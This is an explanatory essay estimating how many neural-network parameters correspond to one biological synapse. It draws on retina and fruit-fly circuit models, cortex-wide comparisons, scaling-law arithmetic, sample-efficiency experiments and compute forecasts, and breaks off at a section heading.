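For *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (2023), Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues showed salamander retinas about an hour of photographs that jittered to mimic eye movements, and recorded the ganglion cells' spikes. They then trained three-layer convolutional networks to predict each cell's firing rate every 10 milliseconds from the preceding 400 milliseconds of images.

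On new images, the networks' predictions for 26 cells were almost as accurate as the cells' own variability allowed. The networks also reproduced effects that researchers had discovered with artificial images. For example, when a regularly flashing light misses a flash, some ganglion cells fire a burst at about the time the flash was due. The model cells did the same. Some units inside the networks behaved like cells in the middle of the retina, although the training data came only from ganglion cells. This is good evidence that the model and the tissue do the same job, at least for the cells tested.

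The networks were small. A network for 17 ganglion cells had about 101,000 parameters: 6,336 in the first layer and 2,880 in the second, which all the cells shared, and 5,408 for each cell in the third. An earlier version by McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, had about 150,000. It did much better than simpler models with about 4,000 parameters, but using more than three layers did not help. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) describes three layers as the apparent minimum for moving natural scenes.

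Even these networks may be larger than necessary. *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations* (Dobek, Jankowski and Krawiec, 2025) compares a rebuilt version of the 2023 model with smaller networks that had some internal memory. The rebuilt model used 227,000 to 422,000 parameters for 9 to 27 cells, while the smaller networks used 47,000 to 60,000. The smaller networks had lower average errors but were worse at predicting when a cell's firing would peak.

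Calculating r also requires the number of synapses. The poster gave no source for its figure of 10 billion, but that is 100 for each of the 100 million neurons that Moravec counted in the human retina, which is plausible. With a million ganglion cells, there are 10,000 synapses per ganglion cell, compared with 5,408 parameters in the model's last layer. This gives an r of about 0.5, which is very rough because the parameter count comes from a model of a salamander retina and the synapse count is for a human one.

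Most of those parameters could be shared, because ganglion cells of the same type do much the same thing in different places. One set of 5,408 weights could serve every cell of a type. Meister said the retina probably has about a hundred cell types. Even if all of these were types of ganglion cell, the whole retina would need only about 550,000 parameters, and r would be about 0.00005.

The models leave out some of what the retina does. They cannot capture effects that last longer than 400 milliseconds, such as slow adaptation to contrast. They also lack recurrent connections, through which cells influence one another in loops. Zheng, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unraveling neural coding of dynamic natural visual scenes*, found that these connections play a key part in encoding moving scenes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also used only black-and-white photographs and cells that responded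 consistently, and 17 of the 26 cells were of one broad type.

Results for other cells vary. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports a median correlation of 0.42 between predicted and recorded firing for 36 retinal cells, or 0.60 after correcting for noise, where 1 would be perfect. Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2024) applied similar networks to primates rather than salamanders in *Convolutional neural network models of the primate retina*.

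The missing parts probably don't add many parameters. Meister said that a model with three variables can get adaptation to light about 80% right. The most convincing test would be to replace a damaged retina with a computed one. People given artificial retinas have so far remained functionally blind, but Meister blamed the electrodes, which stimulate many nerve fibres at once, not the computation.

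The poster was right that learned networks need more computation. The last layer of the 2023 model performs 5,408 multiplications and about as many additions per ganglion cell every 10 milliseconds, or about a million operations per second. Moravec allowed 1,000 instructions per second for each ganglion cell. Scaling the model's figure by volume, as Moravec did with his, gives 10^17 operations per second for the brain, the top of Carlsmith's range. The difference is partly because the network predicts firing rates 100 times a second, while Moravec's programs found edges ten times a second.

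### The fly's visual system

The count is firmer for the fruit fly, because researchers have mapped much of its visual wiring with electron microscopes. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built from such a map. Each of the model's 45,669 neurons stands for a real one. Its 1,513,231 connections exist only where the map shows synapses, and training adjusted just 734 parameters.

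The researchers trained the model to estimate how each part of the picture was moving in clips from an animated film, without giving it any recordings from flies. They trained 50 versions, and the typical prediction of whether a cell type responds mainly to brightening or to dimming was correct for all 32 types whose response was already known. The models also identified the cells that detect motion.

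So few parameters are enough because the circuit repeats. Each of the 700 to 900 facets of a fly's eye has a column of cells behind it, and the columns have nearly the same cells and connections. The researchers calculated how much each assumption about the wiring reduces the number of values they would have to find:

| Assumption added | Values to find |
|---|---|
| Any neuron may connect to any other | 2.2 billion |
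| Cells of the same type have the same connections everywhere | 3.0 million |
| Connections reach no further than five columns | 384,605 |
| Only 604 pairings of cell types have connections | 55,185 |
| The number of synapses in the map sets their relative strength | 734 |

Dividing 734 by 1.5 million connections gives an r of about 0.0005. Including the model's 2,355 synapse counts and 604 excitatory or inhibitory signs, which the researchers fixed in advance, raises r to about 0.002. The model also needs a separate decoder, with roughly 7,400 weights, to turn its activity into an estimate of motion. However, one connection can contain several synapses, so the true number of synapses is higher and r is lower.

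For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary convolutional network with 414,666 parameters on the same task. That count would make r about 0.27. Both models cover only motion, one of several things this part of the fly's brain computes, and the wiring-based model omits electrical synapses and chemical modulators.

Such savings would be much smaller in a brain region where every part has learned something different. Moravec noted that an insect's genome has a few hundred million bits, enough to specify the connections of its roughly 100,000 neurons. The human genome has only a few billion bits for about 100 billion neurons, so it can't specify most connections individually. Genes can specify a repeated circuit once, and the body can build it hundreds of times. The connections that store the words and faces a person knows don't follow a common plan like this, so a model can't replace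 them with one shared set of weights.

The circuits that researchers have modelled well may also be unusually easy ones, as Carlsmith suggests in his report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He describes a group of about 30 neurons that produces rhythms in a crab's stomach, where very different synapse strengths can give nearly the same rhythm. But Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the worm *C. elegans*, told him that no model yet captured even half of the worm's behaviour, although it has only about 300 neurons. Carlsmith thinks the periphery of the nervous system may be easier to model mainly because scientists can measure its inputs and outputs, not because it needs less computation.

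### Millidge's comparisons for language, vision and hearing

In 2022 Beren Millidge made similar comparisons for whole areas of the human cortex. Millidge assumed that each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons has 1,000 synapses, or 16 trillion in all, and allocated them to each ability according to the share of the cortex it uses.

For language, Millidge counted only Broca's and Wernicke's areas, two regions important for producing and understanding speech. They make up about 6% of the cortex. Millidge estimated that they contain 400 to 700 billion synapses, although 6% of the cortex's 16 trillion synapses is closer to a trillion. The leading language models of the time, Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher, had 540 billion and 280 billion parameters. Millidge thought they were near human level at language, better at some tasks and worse at others, which suggested an r of about 1.

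Language models have since grown beyond that. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes r between 4 and 7, but it also writes software and has stored far more facts than any person. If we count only the roughly 50 billion parameters it uses per token, r is about 0.1. Neither figure is a good estimate for language alone. The knowledge that people use when they talk is spread over much more of the cortex than two small areas, so every r in this comparison is too high.

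The comparison for vision gave a very different result. Millidge estimated that vision takes up about 30% of the cortex, or 3 to 5 trillion synapses, while image classifiers had about 100 million parameters and the image generator Stable Diffusion had about 900 million. If r were 1, vision models would have needed to grow by three or four orders of magnitude to match people, but Millidge thought they were already closer than that. The networks may have been more efficient because they shared weights, or the brain may have had the harder job of interpreting continuous video.

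Later models are larger, but r is still far from 1. DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025 for tasks such as finding objects and judging depth, has 7 billion parameters. Alibaba's Wan 2.2, a 2025 video generator, has 27 billion, 30 times as many as Stable Diffusion. That fits the idea that video is harder, but it is still less than 1% of Millidge's count for the visual cortex. Neither model does everything that human vision does.

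Millidge compared the 700 billion to 1 trillion synapses used for hearing with OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper, which he put at 1.2 billion parameters. Nvidia's Parakeet TDT 0.6B, released in 2025, has half as many parameters and transcribes 25 European languages. These models transcribe speech very well, but a person can also locate a sound, follow one voice in a crowd and recognize a tune.

All the values of r from Millidge's figures would be one seventh as large if cortical neurons have 7,000 synapses each, as many other estimates suggest.

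### Drexler's comparison

In his 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler compared convolutional networks with the retina and the visual cortex by computation instead of parameters. AI Impacts quotes the report's conclusion that systems performing 10^15 FLOP per second "exceed the basic functional capacity of the human brain".

A rough calculation for vision helps explain why this is plausible. The image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 FLOP per image, or 10^11 FLOP per second at ten images per second. If that matched 30% of the brain's work, the whole brain would need about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per second. If labelling images is only a hundredth of what the visual cortex does, the total rises to 3 × 10^13, still well below Drexler's limit of 10^15. The answer depends almost entirely on that fraction, which nobody has measured. It would have to be below about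 1 in 3,000 for the total to exceed the limit.

### Bees

A half-joking forum post from 2023 proposed measuring AI models in bees, with one bee equal to a billion parameters. It estimated that a bee has about 140,000 neurons in its mushroom bodies, which are important for learning and memory, and assumed 7,000 synapses per neuron, a figure taken from the human brain. This gives close to a billion synapses. On this scale GPT-3 is 175 bees. It has about as many parameters as a hedgehog or a quail has synapses by the same method, and PaLM has about as many as a chinchilla. The unit helps in picturing large numbers, but it is not evidence that r is 1, because the conversion from synapses to parameters already assumes that value.

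A more serious study, by an intern at Open Philanthropy, compared bees with image classifiers at learning from few examples. The data on bees came from a 2004 experiment by Shaowu Zhang and colleagues. A bee flew into a maze, saw a sample picture and then chose among four others, one of which led to sugar water. During training, which took about 80 rewarded visits, the right choice was identical to the sample. The researchers then tested the bees with new pictures, where the right choice matched the sample only in category, such as landscapes or plant stems. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

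The intern concluded that a classifier from 2019 could do about as well as bees with a thousandth of the computation. Bees needed far fewer practice tasks, though evolution may have given them useful knowledge to start with. The bees also saw the pictures poorly, at a resolution the intern estimated to be only 20 × 20 pixels, so 60% may understate how well they learned the categories.

A thousandth is probably too low, because the classifier did only one task. A bee also uses its brain, which has about a million neurons, to navigate and avoid collisions (Fortune, 2022). A reviewer of the study guessed that the real saving was closer to 20-fold, after allowing for the bee's wider abilities and the chance that it sometimes chose wrongly because it wanted to do something else. University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* describes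 a digital model of a bee's brain that recognizes complex patterns with very few cells. If real bees use so few, comparing a classifier with the whole brain greatly overstates the saving.

### Why the answers differ so much

| Comparison | Parameters | Synapses | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, weights shared within each cell type | 550,000 | 10 billion (unsourced) | 0.00005 |
| Retina, separate weights for each ganglion cell | 5.4 billion | 10 billion (unsourced) | 0.5 |
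| Fly motion circuit, trained values only | 734 | 1.5 million connections | 0.0005 |
| Fly motion circuit, with values fixed in advance | 3,693 | 1.5 million connections | 0.002 |
| Ordinary network on the fly's task | 414,666 | 1.5 million connections | 0.27 |
| Language, PaLM and Gopher | 280 to 540 billion | 400 to 700 billion | 0.4 to 1.4 |
| Language, Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 400 to 700 billion | 4 to 7 |
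| Vision, Stable Diffusion | 0.9 billion | 3 to 5 trillion | 0.0002 to 0.0003 |
| Vision, DINOv3 | 7 billion | 3 to 5 trillion | 0.001 to 0.002 |
| Hearing, Whisper | 1.2 billion | 0.7 to 1 trillion | 0.001 to 0.002 |
| Bee, matching pictures | computation only | computation only | 0.001 to 0.05 |

The values range over about five orders of magnitude, mostly because people made the comparisons differently. For the retina, sharing weights changes the value 10,000-fold without changing the model's predictions. The ordinary network for the fly's task has over 500 times as many trained parameters as the model based on wiring, because it had to learn what the wiring map already supplied. For vision and hearing, the values are low partly because the models do only some of the cortex's work. For Kimi K3, r is high because the model does far more than the two brain areas it is compared with.

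An average of these values would be a poor estimate for the whole brain, because the parts with the highest r need most of the parameters. Suppose r is 0.01 for vision and hearing, which by Millidge's estimates take up about 37% of the cortex, and 1 for everything else. The cortex as a whole would then have an r of about 0.634, which would fall only to 0.63 if vision and hearing needed no parameters at all. The size of a brain-equivalent model therefore depends mainly on the areas for memory, planning and reasoning, where researchers have no circuit that they can compare with a model as closely as the retina.

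## Whether brains get as much out of a synapse as training gets out of a parameter

We can also compare how much language whole brains and whole models learn from. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in 200 million words by adulthood, assuming about 2,000 words an hour. A brain with 10^14 synapses therefore gets one word for every 500,000 synapses. A model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens gets ten tokens for every parameter. Relative to its size, the model gets about five million times as much language as the brain.

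This makes it hard to tell how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to. If a model matches a person at some skill with a twentieth as many parameters as the person has synapses, each parameter may do more than a synapse, or the model may have had far more practice. One forum commenter judged from recent models that parameters are 10 to 100 times as efficient as synapses, which would put r between 0.01 and 0.1, but added that this holds only when models train for as long as they do now.

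### Trading size for training

One forum commenter thinks a small network trained for a long time can reach the same skill as a large one trained briefly. The commenter describes training as a search for a circuit that does the job. A large network starts with so many possible circuits that a little training is enough to find and strengthen a good one, while a small network starts with fewer and has to reshape them over many more steps. On this view, skill depends on total training compute, not on size alone. The commenter points out that engineers can remove many of a trained network's connections without much loss, and that young children have more synapses than adults. Someone else agreed, provided the network starts out large enough to contain a promising circuit.

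At Carlsmith's median estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 operations in 18 years, about twice as many as it took to train GPT-3. If compute alone determined skill, an 18-year-old would be about as capable as GPT-3. Eighteen-year-olds are more capable than that, so either the brain gets more out of each operation or Carlsmith's median is too low.

Scaling laws also allow size to replace training only within limits, which follow from the Chinchilla formula for a model's error:

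E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Suppose a developer has found the best split of a fixed amount of compute between size (N) and data (D). Making the model 1% larger then means training it on 1% less data. The first change lowers the parameter term by a% and the second raises the data term by b%. At the best split the two effects cancel, so

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.

The parameter term is therefore b/a times the data term, and together they equal (1 + b/a) times the data term. With infinitely many parameters, the parameter term vanishes, and the data term can grow to fill the whole sum without raising the error. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^b, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

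(1 + b/a)^(1/b).

With a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which lower the factor to about 7.

Swapping a and b gives the limit in the other direction. Even infinite data could not make up for a model less than about a tenth of the best size. A model half the best size needs 2.4 times as much data, one a fifth the size needs 26 times as much, and one a tenth the size needs close to a million times as much.

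Patel argues that a model as large as the brain would still not learn as quickly as a person. He estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than models, meaning that they need that much less data to reach a given level of skill. Even infinite parameters would shrink this gap by a factor of only 8.5, so he concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

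With the Chinchilla study's values of 406.4 for A and 410.7 for B, the formula implies that a brain-sized network, with 10^14 parameters, that read 200 million tokens once would predict text about as well as a network with 70 million parameters trained on 1.7 billion tokens. The second network is smaller than the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. But predicting the next token is an odd test of a person. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen notes that even GPT-2 seems to do it better than people, although people are far better at nearly everything else. Two learners with the same error on this test can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

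Part of the gap also arises because a frontier model learns law, medicine and dozens of programming languages, while a person learns only a small part of that. If only a hundredth of the model's training text is relevant to what one educated person knows, the gap shrinks from a factor of 250,000 to 2,500. Nobody has measured that share, but any plausible value leaves a factor well above 8.5.

### Backpropagation and the brain's learning rule

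If size can't explain the gap, the brain may have a better way of changing its connections. But Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation, suggested in a 2023 interview that GPT-4 may have "a much better learning algorithm than us". He said it knew far more than any one person, although he thought large language models had at most a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion.

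Hinton's comparison is weak evidence about learning rules, because GPT-4 was also trained on far more text than any person could read. A better reason to think backpropagation is powerful is that it computes a separate correction for every weight in a single backward pass.

Suppose the brain instead sent one reward signal to all its synapses. Each synapse could change slightly at random and keep the change if the reward rose. But the reward would also depend on the changes at every other synapse, so the effect of any one change would show up only in an average over many trials. The number of trials needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of synapses that change together. With 10^14 synapses, a lifetime of about 2.5 billion seconds would be far too short.

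Neuroscientists have proposed several rules that give synapses more information without full backpropagation. In predictive coding, each layer of cells predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and synapses change to reduce the error in that prediction. In equilibrium propagation, the network settles twice, once freely and once with a slight push towards the right answer, and each synapse changes according to how the activity around it differs between the two. Both need repeated rounds of signalling before each update. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested other proposed rules on sorting photographs into a thousand categories and found that they did far worse than backpropagation.

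Gwern concludes from such results that no known biological rule beats backpropagation. He also doubts that humans have a special learning method, because the human brain looks like an enlarged primate brain and has mostly the same genetic plan. That similarity counts against a method unique to humans, but it doesn't rule out a good one that all mammals share. Researchers designed the failed rules around the limits of cells, then tested them on chips that suit backpropagation. Nobody knows which rule the brain uses, and it may not be one of those tested.

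A learning rule that needed less compute would do little to close the gap. One person on the forum objected to backpropagation because it makes training take about three times as much compute as running the network. If a new rule needed no backward pass but learned just as well, the same compute could train a model three times as large on the same data. Under the Chinchilla formula, the gain from that would be much smaller than the factor of 8.5 from infinite parameters. To explain human learning, a rule would have to let a network learn more from each example.

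### Gwern's proposal

In an essay he drafted in 2024 and shared in June 2026, Gwern says he thinks brains and language models may use similar learning methods in opposite ways. Developers train relatively small models on enormous amounts of text, which the models partly memorize. He suggests that a brain is heavily overparameterized, meaning it has many more adjustable connections than its data seems to require. In his account, it learns in large steps, and it remembers less of what it encounters but finds more general rules.

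The idea builds on an effect called grokking. Researchers trained small networks on part of a table of arithmetic answers. The networks soon memorized that part but failed on the rest of the table. After much more training, some networks began to answer the unseen examples correctly, because they had found a method for the arithmetic. Weight decay makes this more likely. It shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which penalizes solutions that need many large weights, and memorizing a long list usually requires them.

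Waiting for a full-sized language model to do this by chance would be very expensive. Gwern proposes to speed it up with a high learning rate, which makes the training steps larger. Large steps can move a network out of a solution based on memorized answers, and smaller steps then let it settle into a new one. He would repeat this cycle many times. He argues that the network has to be huge because a larger network has more smooth paths from one solution to another.

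He thinks this would explain several odd facts about people. Children make strange mistakes just before mastering a new skill, much as a network's error rises whenever the learning rate goes up. People forget most of their early childhood but keep the language and movements they learned then. Some people with extraordinary memories have struggled with abstraction. Solomon Shereshevsky, for example, remembered faces in such detail that he had trouble recognizing them when they changed. These parallels are suggestive, but each has other possible explanations, and a theory built to explain a set of puzzles will naturally fit them.

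Under the proposal, a network would need an enormous number of parameters to learn from the amount of data a person gets, but once it had found the general rules, engineers could prune it to a much smaller network. So r might be 1 or more for a model that has to learn as a person does, and far lower for the pruned model. Some children develop well after surgeons remove half of the brain, which fits the idea that a brain has more connections than its eventual skills require.

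Gwern's full test would train a dense model with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million carefully chosen words. One pass through the data would take about a fifth of the compute that GPT-3 needed. He also suggests two cheaper tests. In the first, researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems and check whether his method makes errors on them fall faster as models grow. In the second, they would train small image networks and check whether the networks resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that fool a network but not a person. He rates the idea "unlikely".

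The blogger Goedecke, in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, thinks the proposal is worth trying but cites two results against it. BabyLM, a yearly contest to train the best model on a small amount of text, has run for four years without producing a leap in generalization. Someone else trained a 9-billion-parameter model on limited data and also saw no leap. Goedecke expects Gwern to reply that these models were too small. He adds that the full experiment might look like a failure for months while costing billions of dollars. That makes the idea hard to refute, since its supporters can always say the model should have been larger or trained for longer.

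A critic on the forum argued that, with the right amount of weight decay, a network can learn general solutions smoothly from the start without memorizing first. Another person pointed out that this doesn't settle whether size helps, because a network might improve without any sudden jump and still need a great many parameters to learn from little data.

### Experiments with limited text

Gwern rejected Patel's calculation because the Chinchilla study was designed to make the best use of compute, not data. It also used older models, ordinary web text and mostly standard training settings. He argued that extrapolating from it shows only that networks can be at least that efficient, and that other kinds of training may do much better. Several recent experiments test this on a small scale.

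In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on many passes over 200 million tokens, close to the amount of language Patel assumes a person encounters. With the usual settings, too many passes made the models worse at predicting new text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. After the researchers raised weight decay to about 30 times its usual value, performance improved steadily with model size.

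They improved the results further with ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models. They extrapolated to an ensemble of infinitely many infinitely large models and estimated that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much data to match it. Without extrapolation, an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each matched the ordinary method with 3.75 times as much data. The advantage seemed about the same at every amount of data they tried, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens.

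The ensemble's extra parameters mattered most during training. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original data. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. This supports part of Gwern's picture, in which learning a skill takes more parameters than performing it. But the improvement came smoothly as the settings got better, as his critic on the forum had predicted.

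*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Chinchilla formula breaks down when data are scarce. The paper reports results for models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 100 million tokens. After one pass over the data, the largest model had a higher error than the smallest, 5.30 against 4.87, although the formula predicts that larger models do better. With repeated passes and strong weight decay, the largest model's error fell to 3.34, against 3.62 for the smallest.

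The formula has separate terms for size and data, so extra data benefits every model equally. Xu and colleagues found that larger models benefited more. They proposed a formula that links the two terms and fits their results with less than a third of the old formula's typical error. Gwern is therefore right that the factor of 8.5 is unreliable for training of this kind. But even in the new formula, size can't replace data without limit. For an infinitely large model, the error above the floor is inversely proportional to the eighth root of the amount of data, so halving it takes 256 times as much data.

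In *q0*, the closest experiment to Gwern's proposal, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, or 18 parameters per token. They raised and lowered the learning rate in cycles, and moved weight decay in the opposite direction. At the end of each cycle they saved a copy of the model, and later copies also learned from the predictions of earlier ones. Combining the copies gave about 12.9 times the data efficiency of a standard small-scale training program, after 960 passes through the data in total.

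Much of that gain did not come from the cycles, because an ordinary ensemble of eight models already achieved a gain of about 10 times. The error fell gradually with more passes, from 3.003 after 256 to 2.987 after 960. The best version scored 49% on a test of easy school science questions, where guessing gives about 25%. Children who take such tests have encountered roughly as many words as the model had, and they can do much more than answer questions.

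Learning from repeated data can also be slow. In training, a program usually averages the corrections from a large batch of text before changing the weights. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that smaller batches worked better when models read the same billion tokens repeatedly, probably because the noise in small batches discourages memorizing. With this and other changes, a model with 153 million parameters kept improving for 240 passes through the data, and one with 1.5 billion parameters for 32. But smaller batches require more steps, which must happen one after another. Min extrapolated that training a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens this way would take more than 20 years. Gwern's proposal would be slowed less, because a pass through 100 million words takes only a few hundred steps at Min's batch sizes.

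| Change in training | Reduction in data needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many parameters | 8.5 times | Chinchilla formula |
| Strong weight decay and larger models | 2.3 times | Kim and colleagues, extrapolated |
| Strong weight decay, larger models and ensembles | 5.2 times | Kim and colleagues, extrapolated |
| Hiding random words as an extra exercise | 1.3 times | Xu and colleagues, estimated |
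| Cycles, copies that teach one another, and ensembles | 12.9 times | Mandal and colleagues, measured against a standard program |
| Learning as a person does | thousands to millions | Patel |

These factors overlap and have different starting points, so multiplying them all would be wrong. Even 8.5 times 12.9 is only about 110. The experiments show that developers have left some easy gains in sample efficiency unused, mainly because text has been cheaper than the extra compute. The gains fall far short of human sample efficiency, but the models tested were also about 50,000 times smaller than the largest Gwern has in mind, so his proposal remains untested at the size where he expects it to work.

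### What the senses add

A person learns from much more than words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that the optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying 10 bytes per second. Over the 16,000 waking hours of a child's first four years, that adds up to about 1.15 petabytes, or 57 times the 20 terabytes of text he assumed for a language model.

A forum post from June 2026 corrects these figures. Measurements in guinea pigs suggest about 10 bits per second for each fibre, not 10 bytes, and the two eyes see much the same scene. That would give a child about 2.4 × 10^15 bits through the eyes by age 12. The post assumes that a large training text has 40 trillion tokens with about 4 bits of information each, or 1.6 × 10^14 bits. The child still receives about 15 times as much, so by this measure people learn from more data than models do.

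Gwern finds this unconvincing because most of what the eyes send is predictable. Someone who looks at a screen for an hour in a room receives billions of bits but learns very little from most of them. Gwern also notes that image models can represent a picture with a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Patel allows for tens to hundreds of billions of tokens across all the senses. Frontier models would still have at least a hundred times as much data, and often a thousand times as much.

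The best evidence against the importance of sheer data quantity comes from people born blind. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and how the brain learns, thinks vision supplies more than 99% of the data that reach the brain. People born blind get none of that data, yet they are about as intelligent as everyone else, apart from tasks that depend on sight. If the quantity of data mattered most, they should be at an enormous disadvantage.

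But blind people still handle objects, move around and talk, so they can learn most of the same facts about the world through other senses. Their abilities show that a person doesn't need billions of visual tokens, but not that words alone would be enough. Patel also argues that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far less language than 200 million tokens. This is doubtful for those who sign from birth, since signing conveys as much information as speech. Deaf children who get little language of any kind in their early years often have lasting difficulties with language.

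Children may also choose their data better than a training program does, by exploring and asking questions. In theory, a learner who picks the most informative examples can learn from far fewer. Gwern replies that real children often choose badly. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and he once spent weeks making a video game character jump into a pit because he liked the sound.

### What evolution could have built in

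Human brains may also benefit from their ancestors' experience through evolution, but the size of the genome limits how much knowledge a child can inherit. If most of the learning happened during evolution, it's unfair to compare a child with a model that starts from random weights. The genome's 3 billion letters hold at most 750 megabytes, which is too little to specify most connections individually. The brain's synapses are estimated to hold 59 terabytes, almost 80,000 times as much. Only part of the genome affects the brain, and people share most of that part with other animals.

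Patel thinks evolution found good settings and goals for learning, while the equivalent of training happens within a lifetime. For example, genes might make a baby pay attention to faces and find new things rewarding, and the baby would learn the rest from experience.

A small amount of information can still greatly reduce the amount of learning needed. Weight sharing, for example, takes one line of code and means an image network doesn't have to learn the same filter thousands of times. Similarly, a network built from the fruit fly's wiring plan had only 734 values left to train. So although the genome is too small to hold a large store of facts, it could still encode structure that makes learning much faster.

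An experiment with language models suggests how much such structure might help. In 2026, Lee and colleagues trained a model on patterns from simple grid worlds, each with a different hidden rule. The patterns contained no words or facts, so the model could only practise working out rules from examples. Afterwards it learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model that started from scratch. It also did better than a model whose preliminary training used ten times as much web text. This head start is useful, but it closes very little of a gap of thousands of times. However, evolution had far longer than Lee's group to find good structure.

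### Fair comparisons and the missing algorithm

The June 2026 post on sensory data argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. A driving network may have to learn much of that from driving data.

The post supports this with a 2018 experiment in which Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects, ladders and hazards in a simple video game, so that players could no longer rely on what they knew about the world. People then took more than 20 minutes to finish, instead of less than two. Prior knowledge made players at least ten times faster in this one game. The experiment doesn't show how much of that knowledge people had inherited and how much they had learned. Any part they learned came from the same limited childhood experience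 that makes human learning look so efficient.

Small models are another part of the post's explanation. The computer in many Tesla cars has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The post estimates that the brain has 150 trillion synapses, nearly 5,000 times as many. If driving follows a formula like Chinchilla's, this difference could matter a great deal, because a model much smaller than its best size needs far more data. Patel's limit of 8.5 applies to models that already have a good balance of size and data, so it counts against this explanation for the largest language models but doesn't refute it for cars.

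For the rest, the post points to methods that let a program practise inside its own model of the world. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program from 2024, learned this way and beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each, though it failed badly on some games that reward long exploration. These methods need less real experience because they use more computation on each piece of it. The post therefore concludes that human-like sample efficiency will probably require more training compute than developers use today, and suggests that the brain's large number of synapses partly explains why it learns from so little experience.

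Patel answers the argument from prior knowledge by noting that models still learn slowly after training on most of the internet. He writes that companies hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill, and that a model may attempt a single practice task hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person, by contrast, can learn a new programming language from one teacher. However, a trained model can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example in its prompt. The main difficulty seems to be turning such quick learning into lasting skill.

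Byrnes replied that no existing algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he argues, companies would have used it, because that would be far easier than what they have done. He says he never based his case on comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with billions of miles of driving data. He also objects to leaving practice inside a program's own model out of the count of its experience. A person replaying a memory is usually not taking in anything new, so this practice replaces new experience instead of adding to it.

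The post's author agreed that some ideas are missing but thought they would resemble existing ones, and gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with a few ordinary additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. That is much less data than companies use now, but hundreds of times more than 30 hours of lessons.

Byrnes accepts that it is consistent to think of the brain as a language model with 100 trillion parameters, whose size explains why it learns from so little data. He rejects this view because brains keep learning throughout life and differ from language models in many other ways. He guesses that a better algorithm could train human-level AI on a single gaming graphics card. Such a card can hold tens of billions of parameters at most, which would put r below 0.001. The post's author, who used one parameter per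 synapse as a baseline, expects training to need at least a thousand times the compute of the best such card.

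## How the number of parameters per synapse becomes a date

Byrnes's guess puts r below 0.001, while the author of the June 2026 post starts from an r of 1. Turning either view into a forecast takes four steps:

1. Multiply the number of synapses by r to get the number of parameters, N.
2. Choose the number of training tokens, D.
3. Calculate the training compute, which for a dense model is 6 × N × D.
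4. Work out when developers will have that much compute.

The first and third steps are simple arithmetic. The other two need assumptions about data and growth, and these can move the date further than r does.

### From r to training compute

Suppose the brain has 10^14 synapses and developers follow the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. A model with N parameters then needs 20N tokens, so its training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N² FLOP. The last column of the table compares this with 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, Our World in Data's estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

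| r | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 10^14 | 2 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^30 | 1,300 |
| 100 | 10^16 | 2 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^34 | 13 million |

A tenfold error in the number of synapses has the same effect as a tenfold change in r. If the brain has 10^15 synapses, every compute figure in the table is 100 times too low.

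Mixture-of-experts models can need much less training compute. With an r of 1 and one parameter in twenty active, a model would have only 5 trillion active parameters. Training it on 20 tokens per active parameter would take 3 × 10^27 FLOP, only about three times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter, counting inactive ones too, would take 6 × 10^28 FLOP. The Chinchilla study covered dense models, so it doesn't show which ratio is closer to the right one for mixture-of-experts models.

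### How much data to assume

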